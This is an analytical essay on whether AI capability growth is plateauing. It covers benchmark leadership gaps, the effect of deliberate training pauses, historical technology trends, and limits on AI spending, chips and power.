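Marcus was largely right about one prediction with a time limit. He doubted that GPT-5 would stay ahead of the pack for more than a couple of months. It led the ECI for 61 days, until OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro narrowly passed it, and Google overtook both in November.

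Marcus's recent arguments are mainly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that no developer has a lasting technical advantage, that the models are unreliable, and that even if they are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Three days later, as technology shares fell, he wrote in *Game over, man* (2026) that the bubble had popped. Share prices can't show whether capability has levelled off, because a company can lose money on a model whose abilities keep doubling. A shortage of money could still slow progress later.

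Marcus's older complaint that promised scientific advances rarely arrive has become harder to defend. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But a computer can check a formal proof, so this is weak evidence about reliability in work that can't be checked that way, where Marcus's case is stronger.

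### Four things that look like a plateau

The most common pause is the ordinary wait between record-setting models. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest ECI score at each point from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the seventeen models that have led since did so for a median of about seven weeks each. At 14 points a year, the index should rise by about 1.9 points in seven weeks. That is small compared with the error bars on GPT-5's score of 150, which run from 147.3 to 156.3. Whether a single new leader appears on schedule is therefore weak evidence of whether progress is continuing or has stopped.

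Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever a model beats the top score, however small the margin. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, kept its lead in June only because Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points less. Slightly better luck on Fable's score would have ended that lead after 47 days. Epoch AI also uses today's scores for past models, so its list of leaders may not match which models people thought were ahead at the time.

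The number of records is a poor guide to the speed of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days, then o1-mini for 96 and o1 for 98, the three longest leads after GPT-4's. They ran from June 2024 to March 2025, when journalists reported the slowdown. New leaders were arriving unusually slowly, but each was further ahead of the last.

Scores also level off when a test is saturated. One sign of saturation is that cheaper and older models keep catching up while the top score stays near 100%. If progress had stopped, the best models would also have stopped improving on tests where they still fail most of the problems.

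A shortage of money, chips or data can slow growth even when no technical limit has been reached. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold, based on Genewein and colleagues' figures. If the time horizon's growth rate fell in the same proportion, a doubling time of 4 months would lengthen to 6.4 months. That would be a large slowdown but not a plateau, and growth could recover if investment did.

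Finally, the best models may not be public. Anthropic's unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the company's speed-up, so a plot of only released models would have left out part of the rise.

### What a pause does to the chart

In 2026 companies also began to slow down on purpose. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. No safety incident prompted the delay. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often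 only a few months apart.

The effect of a six-week pause is still small compared with the measurement error. If a horizon doubles every 4 months and all progress stops for six weeks, every later horizon will be 21% lower than it would have been. On the ECI, the loss is about 1.6 points. An analyst who fitted a line to the year containing the pause would find a doubling time of about 4.5 months instead of 4.

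The real effect could be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving models it has already pre-trained and its rivals may not slow down. It could also be larger, because Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, some of them from teams that make models more capable. Any effect on public charts will come months later, because the delayed model would not have been ready for release in January anyway.

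Longer interruptions are easier to see, but their causes are no easier to identify. The table shows what happens to a 16-hour horizon that had been doubling every 4 months. In the second row, a company keeps improving its models but releases none until month 12. In the third, it stops training for 8 months and then resumes at the old rate.

| Best public model | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 16 |
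|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 16 hours | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Models withheld until month 12 | 16 hours | 16 | 16 | 128 | 256 |
| Training paused for 8 months | 16 hours | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Plateau | 16 hours | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

At month 8, the last three rows are identical. Someone inside the company could already recognise the withheld models, because the best internal one would have a horizon of 64 hours. A training pause flattens both internal and public results, but the company would also be using much less computing power for training. After the pause, growth runs parallel to the old trend on a logarithmic axis, eight months behind it. Growth could be faster for a while if unused chips and ideas had piled up during the pause.

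### How long a silence must last

If a time horizon doubles every T months, s months without progress leave the best model behind the trend by a factor of 2^(s/T). For the shortfall to exceed a measurement error of a factor E, the silence must last longer than

T × log₂ E.

With a doubling time of 4 months and an error of a factor of two, the trend takes 4 months to grow by as much as the error. The frontier also often falls a little behind the trend before a new leader appears. The longest any model after GPT-4 has led is 98 days, or 3.2 months. Adding this to the 4 months gives just over seven, so eight months is a reasonable minimum to wait before calling a pause a plateau.

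| Time without a better model | Shortfall, 4-month doubling | Shortfall, 7-month doubling | Shortfall on the ECI at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median lead) | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.9 points |
| 98 days (longest since GPT-4) | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.8 points |
| 4 months | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 4.7 points |
| 8 months | 4-fold | 2.2-fold | 9.3 points |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 14 points |

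After eight months without a new leader, the best model would have a quarter of the horizon expected from the trend. Chance alone would rarely produce such a wait. The 16 completed leads from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro lasted 49 days on average. If new leaders arrived at random at that rate, only about 0.7% of the gaps between them would last eight months or more.

By this standard, both plateau claims came far too early. o1-mini had led the ECI for 62 days when Bloomberg's report appeared on 13 November 2024 (MacRumors, *AI Companies Reportedly Struggling to Improve Latest Models*, 2024). In August 2025 there was no gap at all, because GPT-5 took the lead on the day it came out.

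Eight months isn't always enough to tell a pause from a plateau. On a trend that doubles every seven months, a fourfold shortfall takes 14 months to build up. Margins of error are also wider for the newest models. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate, and a shortfall that large takes almost ten months to build up even with a 4-month doubling time. On the ECI, eight months is barely enough, because the shortfall would be 9.3 points and the upper limit for GPT-5.5 Pro is 9 points above its estimate.

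If a model is far above the trend when it comes out, progress can stop for a while before the frontier falls behind. Anthropic's Mythos was about five months ahead of the company's own trend, so five months without a better Claude model would only have brought the company back to the trend. A forecaster should therefore start counting the eight months when the trend catches up with the record, not when the record is set.

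GPT-4 is the best example of a pause. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the model's lead of almost a year partly reflected how far ahead it had started. Growth then resumed and became faster than before. Even if a stretch without progress is too long to be noise, it shows only that progress has stopped for now.

### Checking the next plateau claim

Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that a Stanford study published in November concluded that scaling is hitting limits. A forecaster can test such a claim step by step.

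If AI as a whole has reached a plateau, several measures should flatten together. If the ECI and METR's horizon kept rising while OpenAI's records of real work went flat, the plateau would be in one kind of work. So far, Naam has found that growth in those records is slower than on the benchmarks but hasn't stopped. The reception of one model isn't enough to establish a plateau. In *AI #197*, thezvi found OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and people who notice only that it is less useful could easily mistake this for a plateau.

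The forecaster should set aside saturated tests and look at tasks that the best models still usually fail. If models keep solving more of these tasks, capability is still growing.

A forecaster can also check the inputs. Flat results would point to a technical limit if computing power, spending and data were still growing, but not if training had been cut. Pre-training progress can now be measured more directly. In November, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that other developers do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. thezvi reports that OpenAI's figures have improved over time. If perplexity kept falling while benchmark scores stayed flat, pre-training would still be making models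 better at predicting text, but this would no longer be giving them more useful abilities.

Internal models are harder to check because outsiders see only what companies show them. Investigations like METR's at Anthropic can show whether a company has better models than it has released, and OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. Without such access, a forecaster should treat a flat public chart as a lower bound on what companies can do.

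A forecaster should write the forecast down before the results arrive, with a measure, a date and the values that would count for and against it. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the ECI in September 2026. If the best public score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it should be about 176 in May 2027 and 181 that September. If the whole industry lost six weeks, both figures would be 1.6 points lower. Someone who expects a plateau might forecast no more than 170 on either date. A score of 173 in May would be too close to both forecasts to favour either, and the forecasters would have to wait until September.

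## How long do exponential trends in technology last?

Earlier technology trends are one guide to how long those in AI will last, but they have no typical duration. The air speed record rose for more than fifty years, and processor clock speeds rose for about twenty, before both almost stopped rising. Solar power kept growing long after a leading energy agency first projected that it would level off.

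### Air speed

In August 1909 Louis Blériot set an air speed record of 48 mph. In May 1965 a Lockheed YF-12A reached 2,070 mph. The record had doubled about every ten years on average, but the pace varied.

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–1923 | 48 mph | 267 mph | 6 years |
| 1923–1953 | 267 mph | 755 mph | 20 years |
| 1953–1965 | 755 mph | 2,070 mph | 8 years |
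| 1965–1976 | 2,070 mph | 2,193 mph | 135 years |

Nobody has broken the 1976 record, which belongs to Lockheed's SR-71 Blackbird.

The airspeed record rose so unevenly that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* treats the trend as two straight lines instead of an exponential. The record rose by 16 mph a year until the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke it in 1956, and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The Fairey's flight alone raised the record by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate.

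Progress slowed in the middle period as propellers approached their limit. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blades and waste the engine's power. A piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 469 mph in 1939, and the fastest piston-engined plane of 2017 reached 532 mph, only 13% more. Jets took over the official record in 1945.

Jet engines then ran into a limit set by heat. Air gets hotter when a fast aircraft compresses it, and the standard formula for its temperature at the engine is

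T × (1 + 0.2 × M²).

Here T is the outside temperature in kelvin and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. According to The National Interest's *The SR-71 Blackbird Could Hit Mach 3.49 (But There Is a Catch)*, the maker of the SR-71's engines would not guarantee them above 427 °C. By the formula, outside air at −56 °C heats to that limit at Mach 3.3. Air at −69 °C reaches it at Mach 3.5, consistent with the article's claim that the plane could fly at Mach 3.49 in cold weather. At Mach 6.7, about twice the Mach 3.3 limit, air that started at −56 °C would reach nearly 1,900 °C.

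Other kinds of aircraft went faster. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 4,519 mph in 1967, and the uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 mph in 2004 with an engine that burned fuel in air moving faster than sound. Neither counts towards the official record. Heat limited one type of engine, but the trend stopped because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody wanted a faster successor enough to pay for one.

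Few people could have predicted this from the curve. In May 1961, during the last steep stretch, the writer G. Harry Stine extended a chart of vehicle speeds and predicted "near-infinite speeds by 1982", according to *PREDICTION*, an online post about naive extrapolation. His chart curved upwards even on a logarithmic axis, so he was in effect extending a hyperbola rather than an exponential.

### Clock speed

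A processor works in steps timed by a clock, so a faster clock lets it do more each second. *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (Denning and Lewis, 2017) gives the clock speed of the 1981 IBM PC as about 5 megahertz and that of processors in 2000 as about 2 gigahertz. That is a 400-fold rise, or a doubling every 2.2 years. From 2002, speeds levelled off at about 3.5 gigahertz. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have reached about 7,000 gigahertz by 2026.

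Heat was the limit here too. The heat a transistor gives off when it switches is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard's team at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. If engineers cut every dimension by 30%, capacitance and voltage also fall by 30%, and the clock can run about 40% faster. Each transistor then gives off half as much heat. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

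In the 1990s this method began to fail. Very small transistors leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further makes the leak worse. With the voltage fixed, each transistor gives off as much heat after the same 30% shrink as it did before, so fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat. Five such generations would multiply it by 32.

Engineers could still make transistors smaller, as long as they stopped raising the clock speed. They used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. The number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially while clock speed stayed flat.

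### How a trend outlasts its technologies

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, describes the growth in the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Moore had only six years of data, and he extended the trend for another ten, from 64 components (2⁶) to about 65,000 (2¹⁶). Denning and Lewis report that the forecast came true. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time from one year to two. A forecast that kept the old rate would have been 32 times too high by 1985, although growth was still exponential.

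Denning and Lewis attribute long-lasting exponential trends to "technology jumping", in which companies move to a new technology as the old one nears its inflection point, so the overall trend stays exponential. Kurzweil made the same argument in his reply to Modis. The fastest computers became about a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015, doubling in speed every 15 months.

In their account, chips, complete computer systems and the number of users must all grow exponentially, or the slowest of them will hold back the rest. Moore also noticed that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. The market has to grow too, or chipmakers can't pay for the next factory.

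The move to several cores shows what a jump can require. Suppose a program must do a share p of its work in strict order and can divide the rest among n cores. For a job of fixed size, the speed-up is

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n).

If 10% of a job can't be split among cores, 100 cores make the job only 9.2 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. But if users give the 100 cores more data to process in the same way, they can do about 90 times as much work as one core in the same time. Total computing power kept growing partly because people found large jobs of this kind, though programs that nobody could divide gained little from the extra cores.

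This account explains why past jumps succeeded, but it doesn't guarantee another. Aviation also moved from propellers to jets, but the technology after jets had too few buyers. Denning and Lewis were optimistic about computing, though they cited a calculation that components will reach a quantum limit on their size by about 2036.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In 2000, the IEA projected that the world would have 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario in the 2018 outlook had yearly installations declining to 90 GW by 2035. In the 2025 edition, the IEA forecast around 540 GW of annual solar growth by 2035 (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar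 PV Growth By 2035*).

| Outlook | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW |
| 2018 | Installations fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | About 450 GW installed in 2024 alone |
| 2025 | 540–650 GW a year on average to 2035 | Not yet known |

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes how the IEA repeated the same forecasting error. Each year the agency updated its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected that yearly installations would stay about the same, which would make total capacity grow in a straight line.

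Cautious assumptions about policy explain only part of the IEA's record on solar. The IEA can reply that these scenarios were never predictions. The main scenario in 2018 projected what would follow from policies that governments had adopted or announced, so its low figure might have been correct for those policies. But pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) finds that even the most progressive scenarios since 1993 vastly underestimated solar. If cautious policy assumptions had been the only problem, the scenarios with ambitious policies should have been closer to the actual figures.

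Some of the IEA's short-term forecasts, which are meant as predictions, were also too low. In May 2020 it expected the pandemic to hit new wind and solar projects hard. A year later it raised its forecast for 2021 by nearly 40%, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). It did so partly because developers in China were building more projects without subsidies than it had expected. That suggests falling costs were making government support less important, which could easily be missed in a scenario built around policy.

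Extrapolating the exponential would also have given a wrong forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) extrapolated solar's growth and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. Solar's growth rate has fallen, though much less than the IEA's scenarios implied.

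### Birth rates

Alexander finds the same habit in the United Nations' population projections. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the UN kept projecting that the decline was about to slow, but the rates kept falling. The UN had reason to expect a change, because birth rates in some countries have stabilised or recovered after falling to a low level. South Korea's fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 and has since risen slightly. Alexander thinks the decline there may have ended, but notes that rates in Chile and Colombia are still falling.

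A birth rate can't go below zero, so its decline has a limit, but that limit is almost no help in predicting when the decline will end. The decline can also slow without the trend changing. If a rate of 2 children per woman falls by 2.5% every year, it drops by 0.05 in the first year and by only 0.02 in the fortieth.

### Extrapolating 53 technologies

A few famous cases can't show how often trends last, because people remember the most striking ones. Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to acrylic fibre and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Starting from every possible past year, they estimated each technology's trend from the previous five yearly changes and extrapolated it up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

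They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n.

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is that year's random shock. The effect of a shock lasts, so if a shortage raises the price this year, the next forecast starts from the higher price rather than from the old trend line.

For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

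τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from misjudging μ, which adds the same error to the forecast every year. With m at 5, the total is 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for twenty, so the typical error, which is the square root of the total, is about nine times as large at twenty years. Using 16 yearly changes instead of 5 cuts the typical 20-year error by a third.

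The actual errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next, and adjusted the formula accordingly.

They then applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. The central forecast for 2030 is $0.15 per watt, in 2013 dollars. The 95% range runs from $0.02 to $1.13, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013. The top of that range is more than fifty times the bottom, even though the trend was well established, with 33 years of data behind it.

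For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for progress to slow down. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless.

The sample probably makes trends look more durable than they are. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each complete series, so they could have excluded a technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose again. Many of the chemical series also stop around 1972, too early to show how long their trends lasted. The study tested costs rather than quantities, and Farmer and Lafond thought production was more likely to depart from an exponential, as solar production did.

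Costs may also depend on production more than on time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from this law with simple extrapolation over time, and found that both usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. As long as production grows exponentially, the two methods predict almost the same costs. If demand stopped growing, Wright's law would predict slower progress, but extrapolation over time would not.

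### "About as long again"

Alexander suggests applying Lindy's law to a trend that nobody understands, which means expecting it to continue, on average, for about as long as it already has. He dates the current AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in 2026, and he gives a 22% chance that it will end within another two years.

His figure follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend is to last at least x more years, its first seven years can be no more than 7/(7 + x) of its life, so

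chance of lasting at least x more years = 7 / (7 + x).

Under this formula, a trend that has already lasted seven years has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more, and a 22% chance of ending sooner. The chance that it continues falls to 50% at seven more years and 10% at 63. Seven years is therefore the median remaining life, though Alexander calls it the average. The average is infinite, because the chance of a very long life falls too slowly.

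The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which would lower the chance of an end within two years to 18%. But he says elsewhere that a trend's age should be counted from its last change of shape. By most measures AI progress sped up in 2024, so the trend was about two years old, and the chance of another change within two years was 50%. That change could be a further speed-up, so neither 22% nor 50% is the probability of a plateau.

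Past trends can't easily confirm the rule. A forecaster who always says "at least as long again" will be right during the first half of any trend's life and wrong during the second. Moore's 1965 forecast was bolder than the rule, under which a six-year-old trend had a 38% chance of lasting ten more years. In 2000, clock speeds had been rising for 19 years, so under the rule they had a 10% chance of leveling off within two years, which is about when they did.

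An engineer in 2000 who knew about leaking transistors could have given a much higher figure. Alexander accepts this and offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance. He notes that epidemiologists can forecast the end of an epidemic from how fast it spreads and how many people can still catch it. It is also doubtful that people ask how long a trend will last at a random moment, as the rule assumes, because they tend to ask once the trend has become famous or started to look shaky.

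Alexander argues that anyone who expects AI progress to stop soon should either explain what will stop it or accept the rule's odds. Analysts do have some information about AI, though. They can estimate how many data centres companies are building and what they cost, but they can't tell how long researchers will keep finding better methods.

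## Can the spending and computing power behind AI keep growing exponentially?

Spending on AI can't keep growing at its 2026 rate for long, because within a decade it would exceed the value of everything the world produces. The computing power behind the best models could keep growing quickly for a few years after spending slows, since the companies that build those models still use only part of the world's AI chips. Slower growth in these inputs would slow AI progress but not necessarily stop it.

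### How fast the inputs are growing

| Input | Growth | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, third quarter of 2026 | 84% in a year | Company accounts, unaudited |
| The same companies' capital spending, all of 2026 | about 77% | Company plans |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Outside estimate |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 | Outside estimate |
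| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | about 3-fold a year, 2023–2025 | Company disclosure |
| Revenue of leading AI developers, without Google | 4.7-fold in 2025; 8-fold annualised in early 2026 | Outside estimate |

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. Tom's Hardware's "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026" puts the four companies' total for 2025 at $410 billion. Auditors check the annual accounts behind the 2025 figure, but the $725 billion is a plan. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the companies' combined plans as of October at $720–740 billion. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so meeting those plans would take about as much spending in the fourth quarter as in the third. Some of this money is not for AI. Amazon, for example, says only that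 most of its spending is for its cloud business.

The estimates of chip sales and training compute come from Epoch AI, and the revenue growth rates come from Todd. The revenue figures are the least certain, because the latest ones come from unnamed sources. Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July ("Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says"), and Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September ("OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B"). Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so neither company has earned that much in a year.

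### Extending the spending trend

If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass $2 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion in 2030. The last column of the table assumes that world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

| Year | Spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% |
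| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2034 | $69 trillion | 39% |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from houses to power stations. If this growth continued, four companies would be investing more than a quarter of world output by 2034, and more than all of it in 2036. Nobody knows the largest share they could reach, but that limit has little effect on when growth would slow. Doubling it from 5% of world output to 10% delays the slowdown by only 16 months.

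A Goldman Sachs forecast implies that AI spending will soon exceed the limit suggested by past investment booms. The bank put the railway and car booms at 2–3% of GDP, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *估雲端巨擘2027資本支出上看1.4兆美元 高盛批華爾街同業太保守* (2026). In November it forecast that AI spending would reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4% of the American economy (CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026)).

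Most analysts expect growth to slow in 2027. The forecasts below cover different groups of companies, so only their growth rates are comparable.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues, four companies | $725 billion | $1.3 trillion | 77% |
| TrendForce, nine companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| Goldman Sachs, five companies | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | 54% |

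The TrendForce figures are from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and Goldman's are from 聯合新聞網's *高盛預測 雲端大咖將放緩AI支出* (2026). Spending can still rise a lot while its growth rate falls. Goldman expects it to increase by about $400 billion in 2026 and by slightly more in 2027, although the growth rate drops from 100% to 54%. The yearly increase doesn't shrink until 2028, when growth of only 12% would add about $150 billion and take spending to $1.4 trillion.

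These forecasts are weak evidence that a slowdown is near, because analysts have repeatedly predicted one too early, much as the International Energy Agency did with solar power. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that by August analysts had raised their forecasts for 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with a usual revision of 33%. In June they expected spending to grow by only 22% in 2027. Simple extrapolation did better for 2026. In February, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended the trend and projected that five companies would spend $770 billion, close to the $800 billion Goldman now expects.

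### Who pays

Until 2026 the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI calculated from company filings that five companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This proved roughly correct, as the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and generated $542.9 billion in cash, the first such shortfall since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

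If cash and spending kept growing at these rates from the point where they were equal, cash would cover 72% of spending after one year, 52% after two and 38% after three. The companies would have to cover the rest by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on their savings. They remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, but lenders and shareholders now have more say over how fast spending grows.

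Shareholders have become less patient. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value on 29 October after reporting slower growth in advertising sales (The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026)). The same results showed that Google's cloud sales had more than doubled in a year. Growth is slowing in the older businesses that have paid for the data centres and accelerating in the businesses that use them.

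The best argument that spending can continue is that customers are paying for AI. The finance professor Jessica Wachter told Barron's, in the article Mint carried, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue shows people want these services, and that both companies are customers of the data-centre owners. Their reported revenues add up to about $135 billion a year. Goldman estimates that the data-centre owners need around $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. For strong returns, users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026).

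Revenue could catch up with spending, since it has grown faster. The slowest recent revenue growth Todd gives is 3.2-fold, in 2024. At that rate, revenue would rise from $135 billion to overtake the four companies' capital spending in about three years, even if spending kept growing by 77% a year. But both would then be around $3.7 trillion a year, or 2.6% of world output, and revenue would be approaching the same limit as spending.

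### Chips and power

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI (2026) attributes the growth in training compute to more chips working in parallel, longer training and better chips. Leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't keep growing indefinitely.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. If the world's supply grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would need all of it by mid-2029.

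After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would then require spending on AI to more than double every year. Chips' computing power per dollar has been rising about 30% a year, which implies that spending would have to triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

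Growth would slow at that point, but there is no reason to expect it to stop. Suppose chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then went flat. In the last year of growth, the stock of chips would reach about 1.7 times that year's sales. Another year of equal sales would therefore increase the stock by 60%, and the year after that by 38%, ignoring chips that wear out.

Electricity supply may limit growth before money does. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity tripled every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States today. OpenAI forecasts slower growth, to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI takes to mean around 2.5-fold a year.

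Large sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Texas was due two years after construction began, and that Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 gigawatts, should take four or five years. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a developer facing a two-year wait must order a cluster 25 times the size of today's before seeing what the next cluster can do. Investors may want to see those results first.

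Chips themselves are scarce. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, rather than the processors (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). Samsung said in April that the shortage of AI memory would worsen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Microsoft recently cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Todd found that the price of renting AI chips rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year, so the same spending bought less compute.

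### From computing power to capability

More compute makes AI models more capable, but with diminishing returns. A simple assumption is that each equal step on the ECI takes the same multiple of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, then

ECI points gained per year = k × (ln g + ln a).

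With g at 5 and a at 3, the current pace of 14 points a year gives k = 5.2, or about 12 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. When compute growth slows, the effect on this pace will depend mainly on whether efficiency gains slow too.

| Yearly growth of compute | ECI points a year if efficiency keeps tripling | ECI points a year if efficiency slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 14 | 14 |
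| 2.5-fold | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| 1.3-fold | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| None | 5.7 | 0 |

If the time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, 2.5-fold compute growth would lengthen its doubling time from 4.3 months to between 5.8 and 7.5 months. If spending on chips were flat, better chips would still give 1.3-fold compute growth, and the doubling time would lengthen to between 8.5 and 26 months.

The last column follows from a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They reason that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Their model has two equations:

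Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is a standard economic model of research, in which β describes how much harder new ideas become to find and λ describes how much extra experiments help.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is steady only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's compute, the growth rates of C and A are both proportional to that of total compute. Since the time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a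 power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of total compute, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the horizon does too.

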